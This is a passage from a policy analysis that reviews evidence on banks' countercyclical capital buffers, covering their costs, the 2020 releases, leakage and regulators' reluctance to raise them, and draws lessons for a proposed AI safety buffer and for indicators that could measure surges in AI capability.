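The evidence that Miettinen and Nier review suggests that a higher capital requirement does not make loans much scarcer or more expensive, so it does little to slow a boom but also little harm to the economy in normal times. Studies collected by the Basel Committee put the long-run cost of an extra percentage point of capital at no more than 0.02% to 0.35% of GDP. Another study, of Europe, Japan and the United States, found that an extra point raised lending rates by less than 0.3 percentage points. Both results are for capital requirements in general, because the CCyB is too new to have a long-run record.

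The cost is low partly because a profitable bank can meet the requirement by keeping earnings it would otherwise pay to shareholders, so it does not need to lend less. In a model by the economists Jan Hannes Lang and Dominik Menno, the only effect on borrowers in normal times is a small rise in loan rates, because capital costs a bank slightly more than debt. Many banks also hold more capital than required, and they can use part of the excess to meet the new requirement if they trust the authority to release the buffer in a crisis.

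Two studies of actual increases in Europe support this. One, by Bedayo and Galán, found that raising the CCyB before the pandemic reduced lending only slightly, mostly in the short term and at banks that held little capital beyond what was required. The other looked at increases since the pandemic and found no significant effect overall, but some harm to firms that borrowed from a single bank and to customers of banks with little capital to spare.

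Raising the buffer does more harm when banks are already short of capital, because they respond by cutting loans. Miettinen and Nier therefore advise authorities to start building the buffer once banks are profitable again, to phase it in, and to pause if lending surveys show that a shortage of capital is limiting lending.

Banks can also dislike building a buffer even when it does little harm to the economy. In the Spanish boom, the additional provisions took about 15% of banks' net operating income, which Jiménez and colleagues say is why banks disliked them.

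Buffers are cheap for banks to build, which is good for resilience but makes them less likely to slow a boom. If banks can meet a requirement from profits while barely changing loan prices, borrowers have little reason to borrow less. In Spain and Switzerland, higher requirements moved lending from some banks to others without clearly reducing the total. An authority that wants to slow an AI race should therefore limit its speed directly rather than rely on the cost of extra safeguards.

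### The releases of March 2020

When the pandemic struck in March 2020, 17 countries had a CCyB above zero, and most released it in full. The effect of a release depends on a bank's headroom, which is its capital above all requirements, including buffers. If a bank has only 0.3 percentage points of headroom, even a small loss would trigger limits on its dividends. Cutting a 2.5% buffer to zero would raise its headroom to 2.8 points.

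Miettinen and Nier review studies from Hong Kong, the United Kingdom, the euro area and the wider European Union. The studies compare banks by how much they gained from the release or by how far they were above their requirements. In these studies, releases supported lending, above all at banks that had been close to their requirements. In Britain, for example, banks that received more relief were more likely to keep making riskier kinds of mortgage.

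It is hard to separate the effects of the releases from those of other policies that spring. Central banks cut interest rates, governments guaranteed loans and supported incomes, and many supervisors restricted dividends. Two of the studies partly address this problem. The British government's other relief schemes did not cover new mortgages, so those schemes cannot directly explain the British result. In the European Union, the releases had a larger effect in countries with less generous loan guarantees, which makes sense because banks need less capital for a guaranteed loan.

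The pandemic was also an unusual test because official support kept banks' losses low. With heavier losses, banks might have used the released capital to protect themselves instead of to support more lending. But more banks would also have been close to their limits, so a release might have helped more of them. Miettinen and Nier consider both possibilities and lean towards the second because of evidence from the earlier financial crisis.

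Slovenia reduced its banks' capital requirements by nearly 1 percentage point around the time of the 2008 crisis. Firms whose banks had 1 percentage point more spare capital after the release received 11% more credit. The extra lending went to firms with relatively good repayment records, unlike the extra lending after Spain lowered its minimum reserve. So a release in a crisis does not always lead weak banks to make risky loans, but two cases are too few to show when it will.

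Miettinen and Nier give several reasons why banks often want to lend in a crisis, even with little prospect of profit. Banks have already promised credit lines to many firms and would face legal costs for refusing to honour them. A firm that cannot get a new loan may default on its old one. A bank that turns away a sound customer may also lose them to a competitor for good. Some economists had expected releasing buffers to achieve nothing, because they thought banks with poor profit prospects would not want to lend in a crisis, whatever the rules allowed.

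Research on the euro area found that buffer releases worked better when authorities convinced banks that they would not raise the buffers again soon. The Bank of England made this kind of commitment in 2020.

### Buffers that nobody released

Banks also had the capital conservation buffer. Authorities do not normally release it, but banks may draw on it if they limit their payouts. If banks were willing to draw on it, a releasable buffer would matter much less.

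In 2020, banks were reluctant to draw on their buffers. Studies of Europe and the United States found that banks with capital close to their buffer requirements cut lending more than banks with comfortable headroom. In Europe, the cuts were larger at the quarter of banks with the least headroom (up to slightly more than 2 percentage points). American banks with little headroom cut lending to small and medium-sized firms that had few other sources of credit, and protected their relationships with large clients.

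These banks had reasons to hold back besides the limits on dividends. Supervisors watch a bank more closely once it enters its buffer, and investors see this as a sign of weakness. Between the end of 2019 and the spring of 2020, the cost of insuring a bank's debt against default rose much more for banks with little headroom. When banks are afraid to use a buffer, it works almost like a higher minimum, even though they are allowed to use it.

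The banks in these studies may have differed in other ways. For example, a bank with little spare capital may also have weaker customers. But the results agree with those for the releases. Lending held up better where banks had room above their requirements, and a release gave them that room. Together with the Spanish crisis results, this is fairly good evidence that a buffer improves resilience if authorities build it in time and then release it. It is much less certain how large the benefit would be in a crisis with heavy losses and little government support.

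If an AI authority allowed labs to fall below a set level of safeguards only under closer supervision, labs might also keep a margin above that level. The authority should therefore set the level expecting labs to treat it as a minimum.

### Leakage through insurance

Banks can also meet a higher capital requirement by lowering the risk weights on their loans, for example by insuring the loans with credit default swaps. If the insurance meets the regulator's conditions, the insured part of a loan can receive a lower risk weight, so the bank needs less capital for it.

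Aldasoro, Barth and colleagues (2026), in *Banks and capital requirements*, matched European records of these swaps with data on syndicated loans, which several banks make together to a large company. Their data run from November 2017 to April 2024. For each bank and borrower, they calculated

uninsured share = (loan − insurance bought + insurance sold) / loan.

If a bank has lent a company €100 million and bought €30 million of insurance on it, the uninsured share is 70%. If it has sold insurance instead, the share is above 100%, because the bank would lose more than the loan in a default.

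They found that a 1-point rise in the CCyB in a borrower's country cut the uninsured share by about 53 percentage points. The response was strongest at banks that already lent heavily in that country, and much smaller when an authority announced a rise than when the rise took effect. The timing fits the idea that banks bought the insurance to save capital, since insurance costs money and saves no CCyB capital until the higher rate applies.

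Insuring part of a loan can save a bank a lot of capital. A 1-percentage-point buffer on a €100 million loan with a full risk weight adds €1 million to the capital the bank needs. Insuring €53 million of the loan could, in the best case, remove that part from the calculation, which would reduce both the basic requirement and the buffer.

The 53-point figure probably does not describe a typical loan. Across the whole sample, which includes many months with positive buffers, the average uninsured share was 98%, so banks were insuring very little on balance. The figure is also hard to read as an average response, because Aldasoro and colleagues control for everything that changes at a given firm in a given month, and all banks lending to that firm face the same buffer rate. The estimate therefore relies on differences between banks, such as how much each one lends in the country.

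The sample is also narrow. It covers only companies on which swaps trade, about 1,000 of the roughly 24,500 borrowers in the wider loan data, and only 61 of the banks used swaps in the period. Swaps don't trade on small firms, and Aldasoro and colleagues accept that banks may still cut lending to them. The study is good evidence that large, active banks use swaps to reduce the buffer's effect on them, but it does not show that they avoid half of that effect.

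Insurance weakens a buffer's restraint on lending, because the bank can keep the loan while holding less capital against it. It makes banks safer if a sound investor outside the banking system takes the risk, but if another bank sells the insurance, any loss stays in the system.

### Leakage through borrowers

Reciprocity, which ties a loan's buffer rate to the borrower's country, stops a German bank from undercutting Norwegian banks in Norway. It does not cover a company that borrows in one country and sends the money to its subsidiary in another.

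Imbierowicz, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *How CCyBs travel*, a paper from Germany's central bank, studied German companies with foreign subsidiaries. Between 2014 and 2019, ten of the 29 countries in the sample introduced a positive CCyB, at rates from 0.25% in France to 2.5% in Norway and Sweden, while Germany kept its own at zero. The countries acted at different times, so the researchers could compare companies whose subsidiaries already faced a buffer with others whose subsidiaries did not. They give the main estimates in a summary, *When foreign capital buffers come home*:

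| What changed | Effect of a 1-point rise in the subsidiary's country |
|---|---|
| Bank credit to the subsidiary | 10.6% lower |
| Credit to the subsidiary from other lenders | No clear change |
| Loans from the parent to the subsidiary | About 36% higher |
| The parent's bank borrowing in Germany | 4.1% higher |
| The parent's other borrowing in Germany | 15.0% higher |
| The parent's probability of default | 0.09 to 0.10 percentage points higher |

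The parent's loans fully replaced the credit that the subsidiary lost because of the buffer, and the subsidiary's total debt and risk of default stayed about the same. The increase in the parent's risk is small in absolute terms but equals about a quarter of the average parent's probability of default.

The lenders in Germany therefore had larger loans to riskier companies, and Germany's own buffer of zero required no extra capital against them. Imbierowicz and colleagues found that changes in the mix of borrowers within each group did not explain the rise in average risk. With each company's risk held constant, those changes would have lowered the average slightly.

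The groups' trends did not differ before the buffers took effect, and the main results also held when the researchers compared 89 affected parents with similar companies unaffected by any foreign buffer. But the data cover only debt owed to lenders in Germany. Imbierowicz and colleagues point out that a group's worldwide debt may not have risen, since its borrowing from other lenders may have fallen. The result also applies only to companies with a parent abroad that can borrow, so a local firm that depends on one bank could not avoid a buffer's effects this way.

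A Canadian study that Miettinen and Nier cite found that a CCyB increase lowered the growth of Canadian banks' lending to foreign borrowers by 0.12 to 0.17 percentage points. That effect is far smaller than the 10.6% fall in credit to German subsidiaries, which may be so large because those companies could replace the loans easily.

Reciprocity cannot close this gap because it applies only to banks and not to the companies they lend to. Supervisors also see only parts of the chain. Those in the subsidiary's country see the fall in bank lending and those in Germany see the parent's new borrowing, but neither group sees the loan between the two companies. Imbierowicz and colleagues propose that supervisors share data on loans within multinational groups, and suggest that limits on a group's total debt could address the risk.

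### Leakage to lenders outside the rules

Credit can also move to lenders that the requirement does not cover. In Spain, Jiménez and colleagues found that unregulated banks, and regulated banks that the rule affected less, took advantage of the difference in requirements. In Croatia, bank-owned leasing companies expanded their lending until the authorities brought them under the same rules.

Miettinen and Nier recommend calculating the buffer for a whole banking group, so that moving a loan to a sister company does not reduce the buffer required. This does not work for lenders with no bank in their group, so for them they suggest other rules, such as limits on how much a household or firm may borrow, which apply no matter who makes the loan.

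Leakage to non-banks varies. Non-banks did not step in to fund the German companies' subsidiaries, perhaps because the parent companies had already done so. Leakage is likely to be greatest where borrowers can easily find a substitute, as Spanish firms could in the boom, and smallest in a crisis, when few other lenders want new customers. Leakage is one reason why buffers have done more to make banks resilient than to restrain lending.

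For AI, leakage means stricter rules for one kind of use could push activity into another. Customers could switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and a lab could move work to another country or keep a powerful model for internal use. An AI safety buffer should therefore cover a lab's whole corporate group and its internal use from the start, with agreements between countries where possible. After each increase, the authority should check whether risky activity has fallen or only moved.

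## Whether authorities acted on their indicators

A good warning helps banks only if an authority raises the countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) in response, and few authorities had done so by the time the pandemic began. Rochelle Edge and Nellie Liang studied 58 countries and found that 14 had used the CCyB between 2015 and early 2019, according to Brookings' *Stronger financial stability governance leads to greater use of the countercyclical capital buffer*. Miettinen and Nier count 17 countries with a rate above zero in March 2020, so most countries had no buffer to release.

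Authorities had few warnings to act on, so these low numbers do not show that they ignored them. Döme and Sigmund collected quarterly data on the EU countries, Norway and Iceland from 2015 to 2023. The median credit-to-GDP gap was almost 17 points below zero, and the Basel formula gave a buffer of zero in at least three-quarters of the readings. The formula's average rate was 0.16%. Authorities chose a higher average of 0.30%, but they did not set buffers in the places or at the times the formula called for them.

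### What explains European buffer rates

Döme and Sigmund compared each rate, as of the date the authority announced it, with the formula's rate two quarters earlier, to allow for late data. If authorities had followed the formula, a formula rate 1 point higher would have gone with a decision about 1 point higher. Instead, it went with a decision 0.03 points lower, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A delay of four quarters gave much the same result. The credit gap and the credit-to-GDP ratio together explained only about 5% of the variation in rates.

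They then tried the other indicators that the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, recommends. These include loan growth, house prices relative to GDP and the current account. They also tested whether it mattered who pays for bank supervision and whether the authority has a positive neutral rate, meaning a rate above zero in normal times.

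| Difference between countries or periods | Difference in the buffer rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Formula rate 1 point higher | No clear difference |
| Household loans grew 10 points more over two years | 0.25 to 0.40 higher, in models that compare countries with one another |
| Banks do not help fund their supervisor | 0.41 to 0.56 higher |
| The authority has a positive neutral rate | 0.90 to 1.02 higher |

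Döme and Sigmund conclude that neither the formula nor the ESRB's indicators drive the decisions. But they also estimate that countries where household lending grew faster set higher rates, although the link is unclear when the models compare each country only with its own past. Edge and Liang (2022), in *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, also found that credit growth made a buffer increase more likely and that the credit gap did not. In a 2023 study limited to countries that had already used the buffer, Herz and Keller found that rates varied with five-year house price growth and the share of bad loans.

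So authorities seem to have reacted to credit and house prices but not to the official indicator. This may have been good judgement, given how far the gap was below zero. An AI authority with the same freedom might also stop relying on its official index. If it does, it should have to publish what it uses instead.

The largest effect in the table is almost true by definition, since authorities that announce a policy of positive rates go on to set positive rates. Independent funding also went with higher buffers, perhaps because a supervisor that depends on banks for its budget may be reluctant to burden them or may have too little money to do its job. It did not go with closer attention to the indicator. In countries where banks did not fund supervision, a formula rate 1 point higher went with an actual rate about 0.49 points lower. The evidence is thin, because the funding data come from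 a single survey and Sweden is the only country whose government pays the whole cost of supervision. For AI, the link between independent funding and higher buffers is a modest reason not to let labs fund the body that sets their safeguards.

### Decisions that came too late

Even authorities willing to raise the buffer act slowly. Döme and Sigmund note that credit and GDP figures often arrive 6 to 12 months late, and banks then get up to a year's notice of an increase. A boom can therefore run for two years before the higher requirement takes effect.

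Germany's authority set a buffer rate of 0.25% in the second quarter of 2019 but withdrew it in March 2020, before it took effect, so German banks faced a rate of zero throughout. AI capabilities change within months, so an AI safety buffer with similar delays would respond to an earlier generation of models.

### The United States: a buffer at zero

In 2010 Congress told American bank regulators to seek capital standards that rise in expansions and fall in contractions. The Federal Reserve adopted the CCyB in 2013 and published a framework for using it in September 2016. Buckley's *Bank Regulators Signal Changes to Capital Holding Requirements* describes the framework as raising requirements when the risk of system-wide credit losses was elevated. The Federal Reserve has never set the rate above zero.

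Kress and Zhang (2024), two law professors and former Federal Reserve attorneys, argue in *The Macroprudential Myth* that officials have an incentive not to act because they fear a backlash if they slow the economy during a boom. In 2021, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell gave a different reason for not using tools that vary over time, saying "we don't really think we'd be successful in every case" in choosing the right moment.

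No authority could meet Powell's standard, so applying it would mean never using the buffer. Kress and Zhang show that the Federal Reserve is unlikely to act, but not that it missed a clear signal. They point to the historically long expansion of the 2010s, but a long expansion is not the same as a credit boom, and GDP growth is a poor predictor of banking crises.

The buffer was also narrow, applying only to banks with more than $250 billion of assets, which in 2023 meant 16 companies. About 5,000 smaller banks were exempt, including Silicon Valley Bank, whose failure in March 2023 set off a wider panic. The American case is a warning for AI that an adjustable safeguard can stay at zero even when a law creates it and instructs a regulator to use it.

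### The United Kingdom: increases that never took effect

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has been far more active. From 2016 it aimed for a countercyclical capital buffer rate of about 1% in normal conditions, and in December 2019 it raised that target to about 2%.

| Decision | New rate | Planned start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 0.5% | March 2017 | The committee cancelled it in July 2016 |
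| June 2017 | 0.5% | June 2018 | Took effect |
| November 2017 | 1% | November 2018 | Took effect |
| December 2019 | 2% | December 2020 | The committee cancelled it in March 2020 |
| December 2021 | 1% | December 2022 | Took effect |
| July 2022 | 2% | July 2023 | Took effect |

The committee first reversed an increase after Britain voted to leave the European Union, cancelling the 0.5% rate before banks had to meet it. In March 2020 it cut the rate from 1% to zero and dropped the planned rise to 2%. Two of the four increases it announced before the pandemic never took effect.

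The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) observes that the Bank of England could not have anticipated either shock, and so could not have built up a buffer for it. Neither shock came from a British credit boom. Britain's credit gap was negative in both years, so a committee that had waited for the gap to rise would have had no buffer to release in 2020.

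After the release, the rate stayed at zero for two years and nine months and took more than three years to reach the 2% the committee had wanted before the pandemic. By then the shock that had prompted the release was long over. An AI authority may also need years to restore safeguards, which is another reason to be slow to loosen them.

The 2% rate may also be too low for a severe crisis. The Bank of England calculated that British banks would have needed a CCyB of 3.5% to 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. The Basel formula stops at 2.5%, so an authority that followed it exactly would still have set the buffer too low.

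### The Czech Republic: many small steps

The Czech National Bank comes closest to using the buffer as its designers intended. It introduced a 0.5% rate in January 2017 and raised it in steps to 1.75% by January 2020. During the pandemic, it cut the rate to 1% in April 2020 and to 0.5% in July. It then raised the rate to 2.5% by April 2023, lowered it to 1.25% by July 2024 as risks receded, and raised it again in June 2026.

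Most of the increases before the pandemic were a quarter of a percentage point. Small changes are easier to defend, and an authority that changes the rate often doesn't alarm anyone by changing it again. The central bank also has a 1% target for normal times, based on past losses and risk indicators, which the Basel Committee dates to May 2019. For an AI authority, small, regular adjustments might also take less courage than one large increase in the middle of a race.

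### Why waiting is easier

Raising the buffer costs banks money immediately, while any benefit comes years later. In the invented example in the section on warning indicators, only about one signal in eight came before a crisis. An authority that raises the buffer at every signal will usually see no crisis, and banks will ask what the extra capital was for. When a crisis does follow, the buffer may make it milder, but nobody can observe how bad it would have been otherwise.

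An authority that waits looks right seven times in eight. *The open-endedness of macroprudential policy* (2019), which draws partly on confidential interviews with senior policymakers, quotes one official as saying there is "a strong incentive to wait and see". The official explained that in good times there is much more evidence that risks are absent than that they are present.

In 2016 an association of large American banks objected that the Federal Reserve's framework for the countercyclical capital buffer did not identify its costs. Kress and Zhang reply that cost-benefit analysis favours doing nothing, because analysts can estimate the cost of a financial rule but can hardly estimate the cost of a crisis that did not happen. In 2019 another bank lobby argued that raising the buffer would push activity to lenders outside the rules. Evidence from Spain and Croatia gives that objection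 some support, but it is as much a reason to extend the rules to those lenders as to leave the buffer unchanged.

Unclear responsibility also makes it easier to wait. Edge and Liang (2017), in *New Financial Stability Governance Structures and Central Banks*, found that 41 of 58 countries had a multi-agency financial stability committee. Only two of these committees could direct other agencies to take countercyclical action, and eleven could tell an agency to comply or explain why not. Edge and Liang infer that countries cared more about political legitimacy, which they sought by means such as giving the finance ministry a prominent role, than about whether anyone could act.

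The design of these bodies seems to affect whether a country uses the CCyB. According to Brookings, use was more likely where the committee had a legal basis, a voting process, a named chair and the power to act or direct others, and where it had fewer member agencies. Use was less likely where the bank regulator kept sole control of the buffer, perhaps because nobody else could influence its decisions or hold it to account.

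The link between strong committees and use of the buffer is a correlation, and governments that worry about financial risk may be more inclined to do both. The Czech central bank, which supervises banks and sets the buffer itself, is a clear exception to the pattern. As with the strong committees, though, everyone knows who decides. An AI buffer would also need one body with the power to set it, rather than a forum that can only advise.

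### Why rules gave way to discretion

A rule that changes the buffer automatically would remove the temptation to wait. Kress and Zhang propose one for the United States. A published formula would set the rate, using measures such as credit relative to GDP, property prices and the cost of insurance against default. Regulators could still override the result, but everyone would see that they had done so. Banks could also predict an increase and start retaining profits early.

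*The open-endedness of macroprudential policy* traces how European regulators abandoned their initial preference for automatic rules. The committee of European banking supervisors wanted such rules for countercyclical measures so that supervisors would not have to justify an increase in buffers to optimistic bankers and politicians. But the European Commission decided that no indicator could be reliable enough for a strict rule, and the resulting EU law made the credit gap a common but non-binding starting point. Britain's Financial Policy Committee listed 18 core indicators without specifying how it would use them to reach a decision.

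Many scholars explain such retreats by bank lobbying, institutional inertia or disagreement between countries. The 2019 article argues that these explanations assume somebody blocked a workable rule. It attributes the difficulty to financial risk itself. Markets react to what people believe about them, keep changing and can collapse suddenly, so an indicator fitted to past crises may miss the next one.

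The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) planned to publish a "heat map" showing when a country's indicators crossed set thresholds, but decided to keep it for internal use. An EU policymaker explained in an interview that many indicators had turned green just when officials were most worried. Regulators also considered an adjustable rule for banks' reserves of easily sold assets, but dropped it because they could not find measures that would reliably show when markets were becoming illiquid.

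Acting on a good indicator can also cause problems. A rule that depends on one number is subject to Goodhart's law. If officials use their discretion instead, investors may interpret an unexpected decision as a sign that the authority knows something bad. The ESRB worried that markets might treat the release of a buffer as an official declaration of crisis. It suggested a nearly automatic release based on public market data, but this again raises the problem of finding reliable data.

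Kress and Zhang address the worry about signals by arguing that officials would not reveal their private fears if an increase followed from a published formula. They address the problem of measurement less fully, although they cite a formula with 44 indicators that Federal Reserve economists developed to detect vulnerabilities in the American financial system.

Poor measurement and reluctance to act both seem to be part of the problem. Committee design seems to make a large difference to how often countries use the buffer, and it would probably make little difference if poor measurement were the only problem. An automatic rule would overcome reluctance, but it could also set the buffer too low. In Europe from 2015 to 2023, the Basel formula would have given a rate of zero most of the time and an average rate of about half what authorities chose, so automating it would have left banks with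 smaller buffers. An AI authority with an untested index would risk the same result, so it should not tie safeguards to the index automatically until it has a record of readings to judge the index by.

### A buffer for normal times

Many authorities have responded by relying less on their indicators. A positive neutral rate gives an authority a buffer it can release even if it never detected a boom.

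The ECB (2025) gives three motives for the change. Authorities want the buffer ready in time despite their uncertainty about risks, they want to build it gradually to lower the cost, and they want more capital that they can release in many kinds of shock. The pandemic strengthened the third motive because it was a shock unrelated to credit, and authorities could release only a small part of the large buffers that banks held in 2020.

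The Basel Committee listed 17 jurisdictions in November 2024 that had a target for normal times or were introducing one:

| Target rate | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | Greece |
| 1% | Australia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Estonia, Hong Kong, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia, South Africa (proposed), Spain |
| 1.5% | Ireland |
| 2% | Netherlands, Poland, Sweden, United Kingdom |

Two months later, a joint report by the ECB and the ESRB also counted 17, but in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) alone, according to the ESRB (2025). Only 13 of the jurisdictions in the table are in that area. Differing definitions probably explain part of the gap, since the Basel Committee leaves out Denmark and Norway, which activate the buffer early but have no target rate.

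Authorities choose the neutral rate in one of two ways. Some decide how large the buffer should be when risks are high and set the neutral rate as a share of that. Others base it on an estimate of what banks would lose in an ordinary downturn. The Dutch central bank based its 2% rate mainly on banks' losses between 2007 and 2016, when the largest accumulated losses came to €12 billion. It also wanted a buffer large enough to release in two parts, so that some would remain if a crisis worsened.

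These methods need data on losses, which most countries have, and don't require authorities to forecast when the next crisis will start. Judgement still matters, since the Basel Committee's survey shows that authorities with similar methods choose different buffer rates. Australia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom all use past losses, but Australia's target is half that of the other two.

### Whether a neutral rate gives up on timing

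The Basel Committee reports that authorities with a neutral rate believe it reinforces the buffer's purpose. The obvious objection is that a buffer that is always there is no longer countercyclical and is simply a higher requirement, with a cost in every quiet year. But authorities still have to decide when to release the buffer, and they can still raise it in a boom.

How much the buffer still varies with the cycle depends on how an authority uses the neutral rate. Suppose it would otherwise have raised the rate from zero to 2% in a boom, and now has a neutral rate of 1%. It can treat the neutral rate as an early start and stop at 2%, a rise of one point, or add it on top and go to 3%, a rise of two. Most European authorities have chosen the early start, and A&O Shearman's *EU joint report on use of countercyclical capital buffer* (2025) notes that most jurisdictions do not expect higher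 requirements at the peak of the cycle.

In that version, a high neutral rate means that little of the buffer depends on the indicator. If the peak is 2.5% and the neutral rate is 2%, only half a percentage point depends on spotting the boom. The objection is therefore largely correct about the upswing. But authorities rarely managed to time the upswing anyway, so adopting a neutral rate means giving up the part of the design that worked worst. They were much better at releasing buffers in March 2020, when the shock was obvious to everyone.

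Starting from 2% also reduces the harm from mistakes. An authority that misses a boom enters the crisis half a point below the maximum, rather than 2.5 points below it if it had started from zero. A false alarm does less harm too, because the authority can add only half a point. The drawback is that banks must hold the 2% in every ordinary year, which seems worthwhile if capital costs as little in normal times as the evidence on lending suggests.

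Some countries' laws still allow a buffer only in response to excessive credit growth, and the Basel Committee warns that a neutral rate may be hard to justify there. Hong Kong changed its law in 2023 to remove that condition. The ECB and the ESRB concluded that the EU's framework could be made clearer so that authorities could use the buffer earlier and more flexibly.

That question has become part of a wider effort to simplify European bank rules. Newsquawk's *ECB Paper* summarises a statement that the ECB's Governing Council issued some time after July 2025. The Council asked national authorities to maintain banks' current resilience and supported an ambitious reform to simplify the framework. These aims can conflict, because merging or removing buffers could also reduce their total. The subject was still current on 2 December 2026, when the ECB published a speech titled *Effective macroprudential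 policy in an uncertain world*.

For AI, the case for a strong baseline is at least as good. Safeguards that labs must maintain at all times don't depend on an untested index, or on a regulator willing to slow a race while everything seems to be going well. But unless regulators could relax it in a crisis, a permanent baseline would just be a higher minimum, and its designers would have to justify its burden in quiet years on that basis. Regulators would then use the indicator only to decide whether labs need extra safeguards during a surge.

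## Whether AI fragility can be measured

Even with strong permanent safeguards, an AI authority would need a way to tell when a surge requires additional ones. It could watch for jumps in capability, for a tighter race between labs, or for AI spreading into more uses with less supervision. Research groups and labs already measure capability regularly, but their measures differ on when progress sped up. There is much less data on the race and on deployment.

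### One index from many tests

Any single benchmark soon stops being useful, because new models answer nearly every question correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, avoids this by combining many benchmarks into one score. It jointly estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and scores all other models relative to these two.

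In Epoch's data, which run to December 2025, the best score rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. Epoch estimates that the pace rose by 90% in April 2024. It also reports that growth in METR's measure of task length sped up by 40% in October 2024. Around this time, reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering, and labs began to rely more on reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers.

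When two measures speed up in the same year, their agreement could reflect a shared bias, because both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, and RL works best on those tasks. Epoch AI tested four metrics for acceleration and found none in the one built from WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent RL has not focused on such conditions. An authority that relied on WeirdML V2 would have missed the 2024 acceleration.

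The measured speed also depends on which tests go into the index. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a quality score from public benchmark results to track the price of AI at constant quality. Leaving out benchmarks flagged because their questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models (agreement was 0.998, where 1 is perfect). But it moved the estimated yearly change in price by 0.49 log points, which is large next to the main estimate of a 0.73-point fall. Zhu was measuring prices, but the same problem affects any index of speed, because removing a test changes the distances between models even when their order stays the same. A surge index depends on those distances, whereas a capability threshold depends only on how capable a model is.

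Labs also have incentives to distort the measurements. They currently want high scores, and some may tune their models to well-known benchmarks. If a rising index brought heavier safeguards, labs would want it to rise slowly, and a lab could release a large improvement in several small steps.

### Task lengths and their ceiling

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses units that are easier to understand. METR gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt most of the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, which was about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unsupervised, since agents usually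 finish a task several times faster than people do.

The method needs tasks that the best agents fail, and METR is running out of them. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or longer. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For one model, Claude Opus 4.6, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons have doubled about every four months among recent models. At that pace, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers about 15 months of progress, so a surge lasting a few months could go undetected.

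The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But a steady doubling time does not guarantee steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model passing through this easy range would seem to surge without an unusual gain in ability.

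Measurement also takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it does not promise to evaluate every model. It added its result for OpenAI's o3 on the day the model was released, but its results for GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro came 55 and 77 days after release. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks call for judgement, so people have to mark them, which will make a fast indicator even harder to produce.

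### How well a model predicts text

Pretraining loss avoids the problem of running out of hard tasks. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The loss on a text of N tokens is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^loss. At a loss of 0.69, perplexity is 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

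In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), writing for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. METR has since widened the estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

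One advantage of loss as an indicator is that a lab can calculate it as soon as a model finishes pretraining, long before release. Kaplan notes that it can forecast how strong the finished pretrained model will be. It is also less vulnerable to a few leaked test questions. Its main weakness is that it leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, including through RL. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also differed little in loss, although almost three years separated them.

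Kaplan objects to a limit based on loss because large-scale RL greatly increased capabilities while hardly changing loss, so loss misses much of what makes models capable. A limit on pretraining would also push labs to get more out of RL, which has its own alignment problems. And labs could develop better training methods while the limit was in place, then use them once it was lifted. Kaplan was criticising a limit that stops development, but a buffer that tightened when loss fell would give labs the same reason to put more effort into RL.

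Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a model's loss fails to capture. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026, he fitted the ECI score to loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. An indicator based on loss would therefore have missed about half of the progress (confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts whether this figure applies to the leading closed models.

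### Comparing and gaming loss

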